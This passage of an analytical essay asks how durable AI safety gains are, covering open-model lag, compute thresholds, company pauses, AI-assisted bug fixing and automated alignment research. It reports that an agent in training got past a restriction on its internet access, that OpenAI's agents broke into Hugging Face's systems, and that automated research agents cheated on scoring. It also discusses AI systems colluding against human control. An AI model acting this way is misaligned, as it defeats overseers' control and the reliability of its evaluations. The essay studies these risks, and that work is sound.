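Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index of ability, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when closed models have just improved sharply.

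*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag for cyberattacks by comparing two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

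The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and also found its cyber skills comparable to those of a closed model from February, but its overall ability comparable to that of one from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on cyber tasks in October 2026, using the newer GLM-5.3.

| | What the test measured | Lag of open models |
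|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attack | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because some companies that host open models run them badly and lower their scores. The lag seems to be longer for the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which a newer open model beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at exploiting software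 flaws.

Companies could keep restricting access to new models for decades, but this delays the spread of any particular skill by only a few months. If closed access delays the spread of a dangerous skill by six months, and the skill would otherwise be dangerous for 50 years, the delay alone averts about 1 per cent of the total risk. If defenders use those six months to repair the systems that attackers would target, the benefit lasts as long as the repairs do.

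AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November 2026, though AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

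A company can release the weights of a closed model at any time, and nobody can recall them afterwards. A single developer's release is enough to end the delay for everyone. If five companies had similar models and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of releasing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 41 per cent.

Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. If the critic is right, the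 months before an open model's release matter most to the organisations that are slowest to use that time.

### Why a fixed compute threshold covers less each year

Several laws on advanced AI determine which models they cover by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26.

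Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Suppose that reaching some dangerous level of ability takes C operations today, and that better methods halve this number every h years. After t years a developer needs only:

C × 2^(−t/h)

The legal threshold stays where it is while this number falls. Eventually a developer can build the dangerous model without reaching the threshold.

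How soon that happens depends on h, and estimates differ widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. The table applies these figures to a model that needs 10^26 operations today.

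| Halving time | Operations needed after three years | Time until the number falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 7 × 10^23 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 4 × 10^24 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.7 × 10^25 | 47 months |
| 16 months | 2.1 × 10^25 | 53 months |

If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, then in a little over two years a model as capable as one that just meets California's threshold today could fall below the EU's much lower threshold. Lawmakers would have to cut the threshold by almost two-thirds every year to keep covering the same level of ability.

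Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested individual improvements and found that most of the efficiency gain came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. The compute needed for small models has therefore fallen more slowly than the headline figures imply, and a compute threshold may lose its effect more slowly if small models can acquire the dangerous ability.

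Epoch AI's data show the effect in real models. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train and scored 126 on the index in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from December 2025, took about a fifth as many and scored 146. The DeepSeek model is much more capable but falls below the EU threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds. Better algorithms may not be the only reason it needed less compute, because a developer can also save compute by training on a larger model's answers.

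Leading companies spend more on training every year, so a fixed threshold covers more of their models. A regulator who counted covered models could think the law was becoming stricter, even as more dangerous models escaped it. Lowering the threshold would also bring in small developers with harmless models. The EU has a partial remedy: the European Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model that falls below it. These powers help maintain the law's protection only if officials keep testing models and use the results.

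### Promises, pauses and laws

A legal threshold can gradually lose its effect while the law remains in force. A company's promise can end more abruptly, because the company can usually cancel it alone.

| | Start | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| US order requiring reports on very large training runs | October 2023 | President Trump revoked it after 15 months |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | September 2023 | Anthropic dropped it after 29 months |
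| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No end date |
| OpenAI's pause in some training | August 2026 | Lasted two weeks |
| OpenAI's wider pause | September 2026 | To last until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Voluntary, with no legal force |
| EU duties for high-risk uses of AI | Planned for August 2026 and August 2027 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
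| New York's RAISE Act | Due in January 2027 | Not yet in effect |

Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The original pledge had been easy to keep while Anthropic's safeguards seemed adequate. A safety pledge that depends on having a lead over rivals is likely to fail when competition is fiercest, which may also be when companies take the most risks.

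OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own controls. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a much broader pause in training, testing and using its most capable models with tools. OpenAI intended the first pause to be temporary, so its short length does not make it a failure. Its lasting value depends on the safeguards that staff added during it.

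Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. In October, Gizmodo reported that President Trump had named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", but his appointment does not make the accord enforceable. An earlier voluntary White House framework provides for reviews of some closed models for cyber risk. The Next Web reported that it left out open models, whose release nobody can reverse.

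State laws should outlast company pledges because they take more people to undo. Repealing SB 53 would require a majority in California's legislature, though Congress could also override it. Other American state policies have often lasted for decades, but AI laws are too recent to provide evidence. Legislators can also weaken a law before it has any effect. European legislators passed duties for high-risk uses of AI in 2024, then delayed the first of them by 16 months just before companies would have had to comply.

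The US executive order on reporting had neither protection. It took only a president's signature to create, and the next president revoked it the same way on his first day in office.

### What a pause can preserve

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, has examined what slowing AI development can achieve. He argues that if developers need to do a certain amount of safety work before each new generation of AI, and do not have time for it, they will eventually build a system they cannot control. This remains true even if AI systems do most of the safety work, because they need time too.

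A company that is ahead can slow down without anyone else's agreement and spend its lead on safety, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". But the lead runs out, and a company six months ahead can pause for about six months before its rivals catch up. A company can also stop competing and keep publishing safety research, but the remaining companies continue to create the danger.

A pause therefore preserves the chance to do safety work before the next step, but it cannot preserve the company's lead or stop progress elsewhere. Suppose a developer stops training for two years while other people's improvements halve the compute needed to reach a given ability every eight months. When it resumes, it can reach the same ability with an eighth of the compute, or use the original amount to make a sudden jump in ability. Carlsmith lists this accumulated progress, known as an overhang, among the ways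 restraint could backfire. Pausing research as well as training would create a smaller overhang, but could also stop the safety experiments the pause was meant to allow.

Agreements between several developers could last longer. They need not collapse, though many people assume they would because each side gains by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. Carlsmith shows why with an example of two countries. If your country rushes to build superintelligent AI first, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent. If the other country builds it first, the chance is 60 per cent. If both go slowly, it is 10 per cent.

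Let a world led by your own country be worth 1 to you, and extinction 0. If the other country is rushing, you do better to rush as well. If it is holding back, rushing gives you a 50 per cent chance of the world you want most, worth 0.5. Holding back gives you a 90 per cent chance of a world in which neither country dominates. That is the better choice if you value such a world at more than about 0.56:

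0.9 × 0.56 ≈ 0.5

Under these assumptions, an agreement can sustain itself as long as each side believes the other is keeping to it, and inspections could support that belief. But Carlsmith accepts that a government that sees little danger in AI may rush ahead whatever the other side does, and that a strong enough system of international control could concentrate power dangerously. He favours preparing the means to slow down, and thinks even a temporary slowdown could help.

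### Repaired software

Some gains made during a delay can last much longer than the delay. One is the repair of software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use, for example to take control of a computer. When developers correct a flaw, it is gone from the new version and nobody has to guard it. Each correction is therefore a small case of hazard removal, and thousands of them would leave fewer flaws for a dangerous AI system, or a person using one, to attack.

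Older research suggests how long software flaws last if nobody uses AI to look for them. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied more than 200 tools for exploiting flaws that were unknown to the software's makers. It estimated that such a tool and its flaw survived for 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7 per cent of any given stock of secret flaws within a year.

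That low rate of overlap weakened the case for repairs, because fixing a flaw that defenders had found rarely removed one that an attacker had also found. Repairs are worth more if AI lets defenders find nearly all the flaws that an attacker could find.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter examined whether software becomes safer as it ages. They traced 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. People reported fewer flaws in the oldest code as time went on, which suggests that fewer remained. The decline was slow, as half of the flaws present from the start took at least 2.6 years to be found.

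#### Flaws that AI found in 2026

Progress was much faster in 2026 for the web browser Firefox. Its developer, Mozilla, used Anthropic's models to search the code for security flaws, and had them write and run a test for each suspected flaw to rule out false alarms. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026. They fixed 258 in all of 2025, according to monthly figures collected by the programmer Simon Willison.

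Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws, and Mozilla rated 180 of these as high-severity. Mozilla's published sample included a 15-year-old flaw and a 20-year-old flaw that years of automated testing and inspection by outside experts had missed. A single severe flaw is rarely enough to attack Firefox, because the browser has several layers of defence. More than 100 people contributed code to the repairs.

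Mozilla also found that the AI model tried one type of attack many times and never succeeded. Some years earlier, researchers had repeatedly escaped the browser's protected area by exploiting a weakness in how it handled certain shared objects. Developers changed the design so that nobody could alter those objects, instead of correcting each case. This kind of change resembles elimination in the hierarchy of controls, and should last longer than individual repairs because it also covers flaws that nobody has found yet.

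Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that developers are getting close to being able to find every flaw. It argues that the number of possible mistakes is limited because people designed Firefox in parts that a person can understand. An expert with enough time could have found every flaw that the AI found. In May, however, Mozilla said that it had not yet found all the hidden flaws in Firefox.

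Other software projects have found it harder to keep up with reported flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to its models to secure important software, and Anthropic also scans software that volunteers maintain. By May 2026 developers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and some had asked it to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

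Those 217 fixes are 0.6 per cent of the findings, but the true share is probably higher. Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws in a single release, so the ledger evidently omits some repairs by Anthropic's partners. Some findings were also of little use, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes human review as the bottleneck. Even allowing for these problems, AI has made it much easier to find flaws but has not made repairs easier to the same extent.

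Rushed software repairs can cause new failures. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. They also describe failures that week at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and other organisations, which suggest that the rush to install fixes was breaking working systems.

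A software patch removes the hazard only from computers that receive it. Publishing a patch can reveal where the flaw was, and research by both Anthropic and Epoch AI indicates that AI has made it easier to attack people who have not yet updated, so a patch can temporarily raise their risk. Old devices that no longer get updates may keep the flaw until someone throws them away.

#### Whether new code refills the stock

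The benefit of removing a hazard lasts only if the hazard does not return. Repaired software can become vulnerable again because programmers add new flaws. In Ozment and Schechter's study of OpenBSD, 38 per cent of the reported vulnerabilities had entered the code after the study period began, so new vulnerabilities were being added even as the old code improved.

A simple model shows where this leads. Suppose programmers add a flaws a year, and developers find and fix each existing flaw at a rate of d a year. The stock stops changing when additions equal repairs, which happens at:

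stock = a ÷ d

With 100 new flaws a year and an annual repair rate of 0.2, the number of unrepaired flaws settles at 500. If AI raises the repair rate to 0.8, the number falls to 125. If AI also helps programmers write three times as much code with the same density of flaws, the number settles at 375, and most of the improvement is lost.

Clearing old flaws in one large effort therefore has a lasting effect only if somebody keeps searching or if new code contains fewer mistakes. Mozilla plans to scan each change as developers submit it. Catching flaws at that stage keeps them from reaching users, so it lowers a instead of raising d. Mozilla also warns that AI could make programs too complicated for people to understand, and flaws might then multiply faster than anyone could find them. Firefox's monthly count of serious flaws after the old ones have gone will be better evidence of a lasting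 improvement than the record number of repairs.

### Safety research as protective knowledge

Developers can reuse scanning tools on different programs, and they can similarly apply safety research to different AI models. A published method for training a model not to flatter its users is protective knowledge that remains available even if the company that developed it closes.

AI systems have begun to produce such methods themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each, five copies of an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents saw their scores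 on several tests but not the questions, and another test stayed hidden from them.

In all ten cases the best method improved behaviour on the hidden test, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods largely preserved the models' scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. When the agents worked towards only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

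Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the ten behaviours. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. The comparison favours the agents, because only the agents could revise their methods after seeing results. Their best score was also the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so luck will have raised it somewhat.

The agents' cost may matter more for durability than the contest does, because this barrier is easier to maintain if safety training can be repeated cheaply for each new model. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. In a further experiment, a less capable model spent about 60 hours preparing training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on them, that version scored 65 per cent on a safety test covering the ten behaviours, compared with 72 per cent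 for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training.

Written knowledge helped the agents succeed. Their score for flattery fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent when they worked without a survey of earlier research, and from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent when they could not read one another's results. Each comparison rests on a single run, so it is only suggestive. The agents also had to describe every method in a short paper before testing it, and an automated reviewer rejected papers that left out details needed to repeat the work. These papers recorded the agents' methods more completely than nuclear weapons designers ever managed to record their skills.

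The methods may still fail where they are most needed. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which is how developers usually add new skills. The agents could work only on problems that existing tests measure, so they had no way to target new or rare failures. Reviewers caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

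Errors can persist, just as discoveries can. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much safety research involves questions whose answers are hard for people to check. Automated researchers could repeat the same hidden mistake throughout convincing work, leading developers to trust an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by choosing behaviours that tests can score. A mistaken result on a question that is harder to test could spread through later research before anyone noticed it.

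### Findings that could outlast today's models

Protective knowledge can also become useless without being lost, if it applies only to a kind of AI that nobody builds any more. The table sorts several findings by what they depend on. The last column is a judgement, since nobody can test these findings on designs that do not exist yet.

| Finding or method | What it depends on | Would it survive a new design? |
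|---|---|---|
| Changing the internal signal that makes a model refuse | How current models represent refusal | Probably not without new research |
| Reading a model's chain of thought | A model that writes out its reasoning | Only if the new design does so too |
| Examples that teach a model not to flatter | A model that learns from examples | Probably, with new examples |
| Keeping one test hidden from whoever trains the model | People judging models by tests | Yes |
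| Correcting flaws in ordinary software | Attackers needing those flaws | Yes |

The methods in the August study worked on larger models, but all of these were language models of broadly similar design. This is evidence that the findings hold for larger models, but much weaker evidence that they would hold for AI built differently. A change of design can weaken a method that people still fully understand, as happened when chain-of-thought monitoring became less reliable with OpenAI's Astra.

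Findings about how to test a model should last longer than findings about what happens inside one. A developer in 2040 may have no use for a technique for editing refusals in a 2026 language model, but will still need to know that a system trained to do well on one test may not behave well on another. However, Chen and colleagues note that the tests themselves become too easy as models improve, so someone has to keep writing harder ones.

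## Whether AI is an outlier

One reason to suspect that gains in AI safety are unusually short-lived is that a change in how developers build models can make a safety method useless. The full argument rests on four claims: AI has no stock that anyone could destroy; its dangerous knowledge consists of files that people can copy perfectly; the danger grows within months, so a fixed barrier soon protects less; and other fields have won permanent gains.

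The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan nearly make this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They oppose AI nonproliferation, which tries to keep the most capable AI out of dangerous hands by restricting who may release or use it. They expect such restrictions to face "constant erosion", because AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium and rivals can match the best models within months.

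### Stocks of models and chips

An unreleased AI model is a hazard stock. The company that developed it can identify the computers that hold its weights and could delete every copy. The rebuild time would be short, though, because a company that kept its data, code and engineers could train the model again within months. Once the weights are public, nobody can find all the copies.

Advanced chips are easier to count, and a rough calculation shows how many a developer needs. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40 per cent of that. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days. Using 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, to train a model in that time would therefore take:

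10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips

That many chips use about 40 megawatts, enough electricity for tens of thousands of homes, and the buildings and cooling equipment are visible from the air. Only a few companies can make such chips. Inspectors could therefore track much of the equipment used to train the largest models.

Persuading governments to destroy AI chips would be much harder than persuading them to give up highly enriched uranium, because the same chips help people forecast the weather, design drugs and run harmless chatbots. Highly enriched uranium has only a few civilian uses, and South Africa has still kept its stock for decades. A country that gave up its data centres would lose far more than one that gave up its uranium.

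Counting chips also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the same ability would take about 1,300 H100s after three years, and fewer if the chips are newer. Running a trained model takes even less hardware, and a single server is enough for many open-weight models.

Chips are a better target than uranium in one respect, because AI chips wear out or become outdated within several years, while uranium-235 lasts for hundreds of millions. If manufacturers stopped supplying a country, its useful stock would shrink without anyone destroying it. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. Kapoor and Narayanan consider these controls a modest measure for preserving a technical lead, but a weak way to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, since people abroad can download open-weight models or pay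 for access to closed ones.

AI therefore has a physical stock, and controlling it could slow the creation of new models but would do little about models that people have already downloaded.

### Knowledge that people can copy

An AI model file can spread much faster than bomb material. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are public. Makrehchi also observes that AI production remains concentrated in a few companies because of the scale it requires. Downloading a model lets someone use it but doesn't give them the ability to make one.

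The claim about copying is largely right for somebody who wants to use a model, because for that purpose the weights are more like a finished product than a blueprint. Libya's weapon documents were of little use because nobody in the country could evaluate them. Running a downloaded model takes no comparable expertise, and the model performs as well for anyone with suitable hardware as it does for the company that trained it.

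Making a better model still takes skill, money and hardware. Engineers have to choose the training data, keep thousands of chips working together for months and recognise when a run is going wrong. Some of this skill is tacit, so the argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented may partly apply to AI. If every leading developer stopped for two generations, some of these skills would probably disappear.

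After a long halt in AI development, published papers, code and working models would remain. Unlike a stored warhead, a stored model can answer questions about how to build another one. Restarting AI development might therefore be easier than restarting a weapons programme, if the necessary chips were available.

Other fields also have dangerous knowledge that can be copied perfectly, such as the smallpox genome sequence. But someone who downloads the sequence still needs a laboratory, materials and skilled work to make the virus. AI is more unusual in how little work remains after someone has copied the model file.

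### How fast the danger grows

In biotechnology, the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen almost as fast as the compute needed to train a language model, which has halved every eight months. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $525 in 2022. That is 17 halvings in a little under 21 years, or one about every 14 months.

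These figures do not show that the two hazards grow at similar speeds. Sequencing only reads DNA, which is mostly harmless, and the price of making DNA to order has fallen more slowly. AI developers also spend more on training each year, so the best models improve faster than the fall in compute needs alone suggests. OpenAI's own cybersecurity ratings rose from High to Critical in about seven months, faster than any common measure of biological weapons risk has risen.

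Progress in AI is uneven, however. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a virology test on which human experts averaged 22 per cent. Mythos 5, released only to selected partners in June 2026, scored 56 per cent, while its predecessor from April had scored 57 per cent. A barrier against one kind of misuse may therefore face a sudden jump in danger and then little change for several months.

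Biotechnology may also speed up because scientists now use AI. *Silicon meets DNA*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of them worked. Sella Nevo, who directs a centre on AI and security at RAND, told the newspaper that nobody knows exactly how fast AI's abilities in biology will advance. The evidence supports the claim that AI is moving faster today, but it doesn't show that the gap will last.

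#### When a safeguard lets the danger grow

A more radical argument is that a lasting barrier against a growing hazard can be worse than none. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk helps her climb higher, so she falls further. Similarly, a safety measure that postpones the first serious AI failure gives developers time to build a more powerful system, so the failure does more damage.

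The three philosophers say that this argument does not apply to most safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments does not obviously make them more dangerous, and locking a door does not make burglars more powerful. They present the argument as a puzzle in which people who want to make AI safe need to explain which of its assumptions is wrong.

The weakest assumption is that failure is certain. Suppose the damage from a failure doubles every year and a safeguard delays the failure by three years. The failure would do eight times as much damage, but the safeguard would still lower the expected damage if it also reduced the chance of ever failing from certainty to less than one in eight.

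Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safeguards can become reliable enough while AI keeps gaining power. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices, and each step towards perfect reliability is harder than the last, but causing damage does not require such precision. They also consider measures that limit the harm from a failure, like a net below a climber. Repairing software that a dangerous AI system might attack is one such measure, and it helps even if a failure is certain.

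AI shares this problem with solar geoengineering, which also lets a danger build up behind a working barrier if people keep emitting carbon dioxide. In both cases, the barrier's value depends on how people use the time it provides.

### Permanent gains in other fields

Permanent gains are less common elsewhere than the argument about AI assumes. The table gives one example of each type in four fields.

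| | Hazard removal | Barrier maintenance | Persisting knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Diluting 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium | International inspections | Iranian engineers' skill with centrifuges |
| Biological | Destroying laboratory samples of rinderpest virus | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | The published smallpox sequence |
| Climate | Turning carbon dioxide into rock in Iceland | A carbon tax | How to mine and burn coal |
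| AI | Correcting a security flaw in Firefox | Filters on requests to a model | Published methods for training models |

Every field has examples of all three types. Each example of hazard removal eliminated only part of the hazard, and other supplies of weapons uranium, virus samples and carbon dioxide remain, as do other software flaws. Most of the protection in each field comes from barriers that people maintain.

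Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments did not need to rebuild the nuclear nonproliferation system every few years, but they also say that enforcing it took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. Nuclear barriers have therefore needed constant upkeep but less frequent redesign. Inspectors still look for uranium and plutonium, as they did in 1970, while engineers may have to redesign an AI monitor when the next model works differently.

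Some barriers against risks other than AI also need frequent redesign. Influenza viruses change so quickly that WHO reviews the recommended composition of flu vaccines twice a year. Health services have maintained this barrier for decades, although it protects people less well in years when the vaccine is a poor match. A barrier can therefore last a long time even if each version quickly becomes outdated, provided that somebody has the money and expertise to make the next one.

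AI has nothing comparable to the eradication of smallpox, a disease that killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. But people have eradicated only two infectious diseases, almost two centuries or more after learning to prevent smallpox by vaccination. Comparing AI safety with smallpox eradication compares a young field with the greatest success of a much older one. A fairer comparison would include measles vaccination, which has also prevented a great many deaths but still depends on each new generation of parents vaccinating their children.

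### A task without end or a dangerous period

If AI safety depends mostly on maintained barriers, people need to know how long they will have to maintain them. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who also worked on the study of filtered training data, expects the work never to finish. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* (2025), he argues that if AI transforms the world and humanity survives, either one group controls the technology worldwide or the technology spreads.

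Casper considers worldwide control unlikely. In the 1940s nuclear weapons might have allowed one country to dominate the world, but none did. If AI spreads instead, some of its developers will almost inevitably be reckless or malicious, and better methods for making AI follow its operator's intentions will not stop them. Casper points out that nuclear technology already does what its users want very reliably, yet the danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions and politics.

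Casper therefore wants people in AI safety to put more effort into government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters. A critic replying to his post objects that technical work is still necessary, just as high-security laboratories were worth inventing even though some scientists study dangerous viruses without them. The critic adds that different people can work on inventing safeguards and on getting others to use them. Casper agrees that technical solutions should exist, but thinks it more likely than not that existing methods are already good enough.

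The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents makes that last judgement harder to accept. The attack may have resulted as much from careless containment as from inadequate training methods, so it does not refute Casper's larger point about institutions. But it suggests that even well-funded developers who want to control their systems cannot yet do so reliably.

#### If the danger is a transition

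Another commenter on Casper's post rejects the idea of an endless task, arguing that humanity faces a critical period of "a few decades at most", during which it will hand control to much more capable successors. These might be AI systems, or people whose abilities technology has greatly increased. They would coordinate more easily, so most of today's institutional problems would no longer matter.

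This view treats advanced AI as a transition risk, so brief protection could be enough and a good outcome could be a lasting gain. Casper replies that the argument seems to assume ordinary institutions will lose control, which he considers unlikely. He adds that people can use such a view to justify harmful actions. The commenter answers that institutions have always changed with technology, and that being smarter could help people solve coordination problems honestly.

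The longer the transition, the less a temporary gain is worth relative to a permanent one. If the risk in the three-year example is spread over 30 years instead, the value of a barrier with a lapse rate of 5 per cent a year falls from 93 to 52 per cent of a permanent gain's value, and the value of a gain that halves every year falls from 42 to 5 per cent. A transition of "a few decades" would therefore be long enough for most barriers to need repair, even if the danger eventually ended.

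Nobody can yet test whether the danger from AI would end after the transition to very capable systems. If many governments and companies own such systems afterwards, misuse would remain a state risk, meaning one that continues for as long as those conditions do. A bad outcome could also last, because if the new systems were uncontrollable, people might not get another chance to restore safeguards they had let lapse.

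#### When safety costs the most

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt describes such a transition in more detail. He uses the term "safety tax" for how much people need to invest in safety to stay safe as a technology advances. He thinks the tax is fairly low for the first AI systems about as capable as humans, highest for systems somewhat more capable than humans, and low again for extremely capable ones.

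His reasons differ for each stage. An AI system about as capable as a person would struggle to build an independent base of power or secretly run a leading research laboratory. Moderately more capable systems could do much more damage, and people might still lack good ways to control them. By the time much stronger systems are possible, researchers and earlier AI systems may have worked out how to build them to need little supervision.

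AI can also change how much extra work it takes to make later AI safe, known as the safety tax. The tax falls if developers automate safety research faster than research on new abilities, and rises if they do the reverse. Cotton-Barratt suspects that research on abilities will be easier to automate at first because its results are easier to measure. Chen and colleagues' experiment with automated safety researchers is consistent with this, since their agents could work only on problems that existing tests measured.

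If he is right, a protection that works today but lapses before the most dangerous stage will leave much of the risk in place. Governments would need agreements that let developers spend heavily on safety during that stage, when the pressure to move quickly may also be greatest. AI systems that help people negotiate or check agreements would be particularly valuable if they arrived before then.

Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in this picture, and he based the shape of his curve on reasoning rather than measurement. A new kind of AI could make earlier safety methods obsolete and raise the safety tax again, though he expects some general lessons to remain useful. Even if safe AI costs only slightly more than unsafe AI, governments may still need to stop reckless developers from choosing the cheaper option, which relates to Casper's concern about institutions.

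### Resilience and the risk of sudden failure

Narayanan worries more about what happens when a protection fails than about how long it lasts. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, he argues that many safety proposals make society more fragile. They try to prevent a dangerous situation, such as one in which anyone can obtain powerful AI. If the restriction works for years and then fails, people face a very capable system without having practised on weaker ones.

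Arvind Narayanan prefers resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. This approach could include paying experts to report software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and helping hospitals and power companies defend their computers.

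Suppose one restriction removes 90 per cent of a risk and lapses at a rate of 5 per cent a year. After ten years, there is a 39 per cent chance that all of its protection has gone. Now suppose ten defences each provide a tenth of that protection and lapse independently at the same rate. The average protection after ten years is the same, but the chance that all ten have failed is only about 1 in 11,000. People can also repair failed defences while the others are still working.

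Real defences do not fail independently. A budget crisis could close several programmes at once, and a new AI model could defeat several kinds of computer security in the same month. Resilience also needs more maintenance by more people. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has a poor record at this work because the work requires legislators, agencies and local organisations to cooperate, whereas a president can impose some restrictions alone.

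Cotra doubts that defenders will always have the advantage. If powerful AI systems share hidden aims, they might work together against human control, and people could not rely on some to restrain others. She also fears that the largest changes will happen inside AI companies before outsiders have time to build defences. Narayanan expects the effects on the rest of the world to be gradual, but agrees that outsiders should be able to see how companies use AI internally. Such access would help show which of them is right.

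Restrictions and resilience can work together. Kapoor and Narayanan accept restricting access in the short term to give defenders time, but they object to treating restriction as the main protection.

### How AI could shorten gains in other fields

AI may also be unusual in that it could make reductions in risk in other fields less durable. If an AI model can replace some of the skill needed to restore a hazard, rebuilding it takes less time and more people can attempt it.

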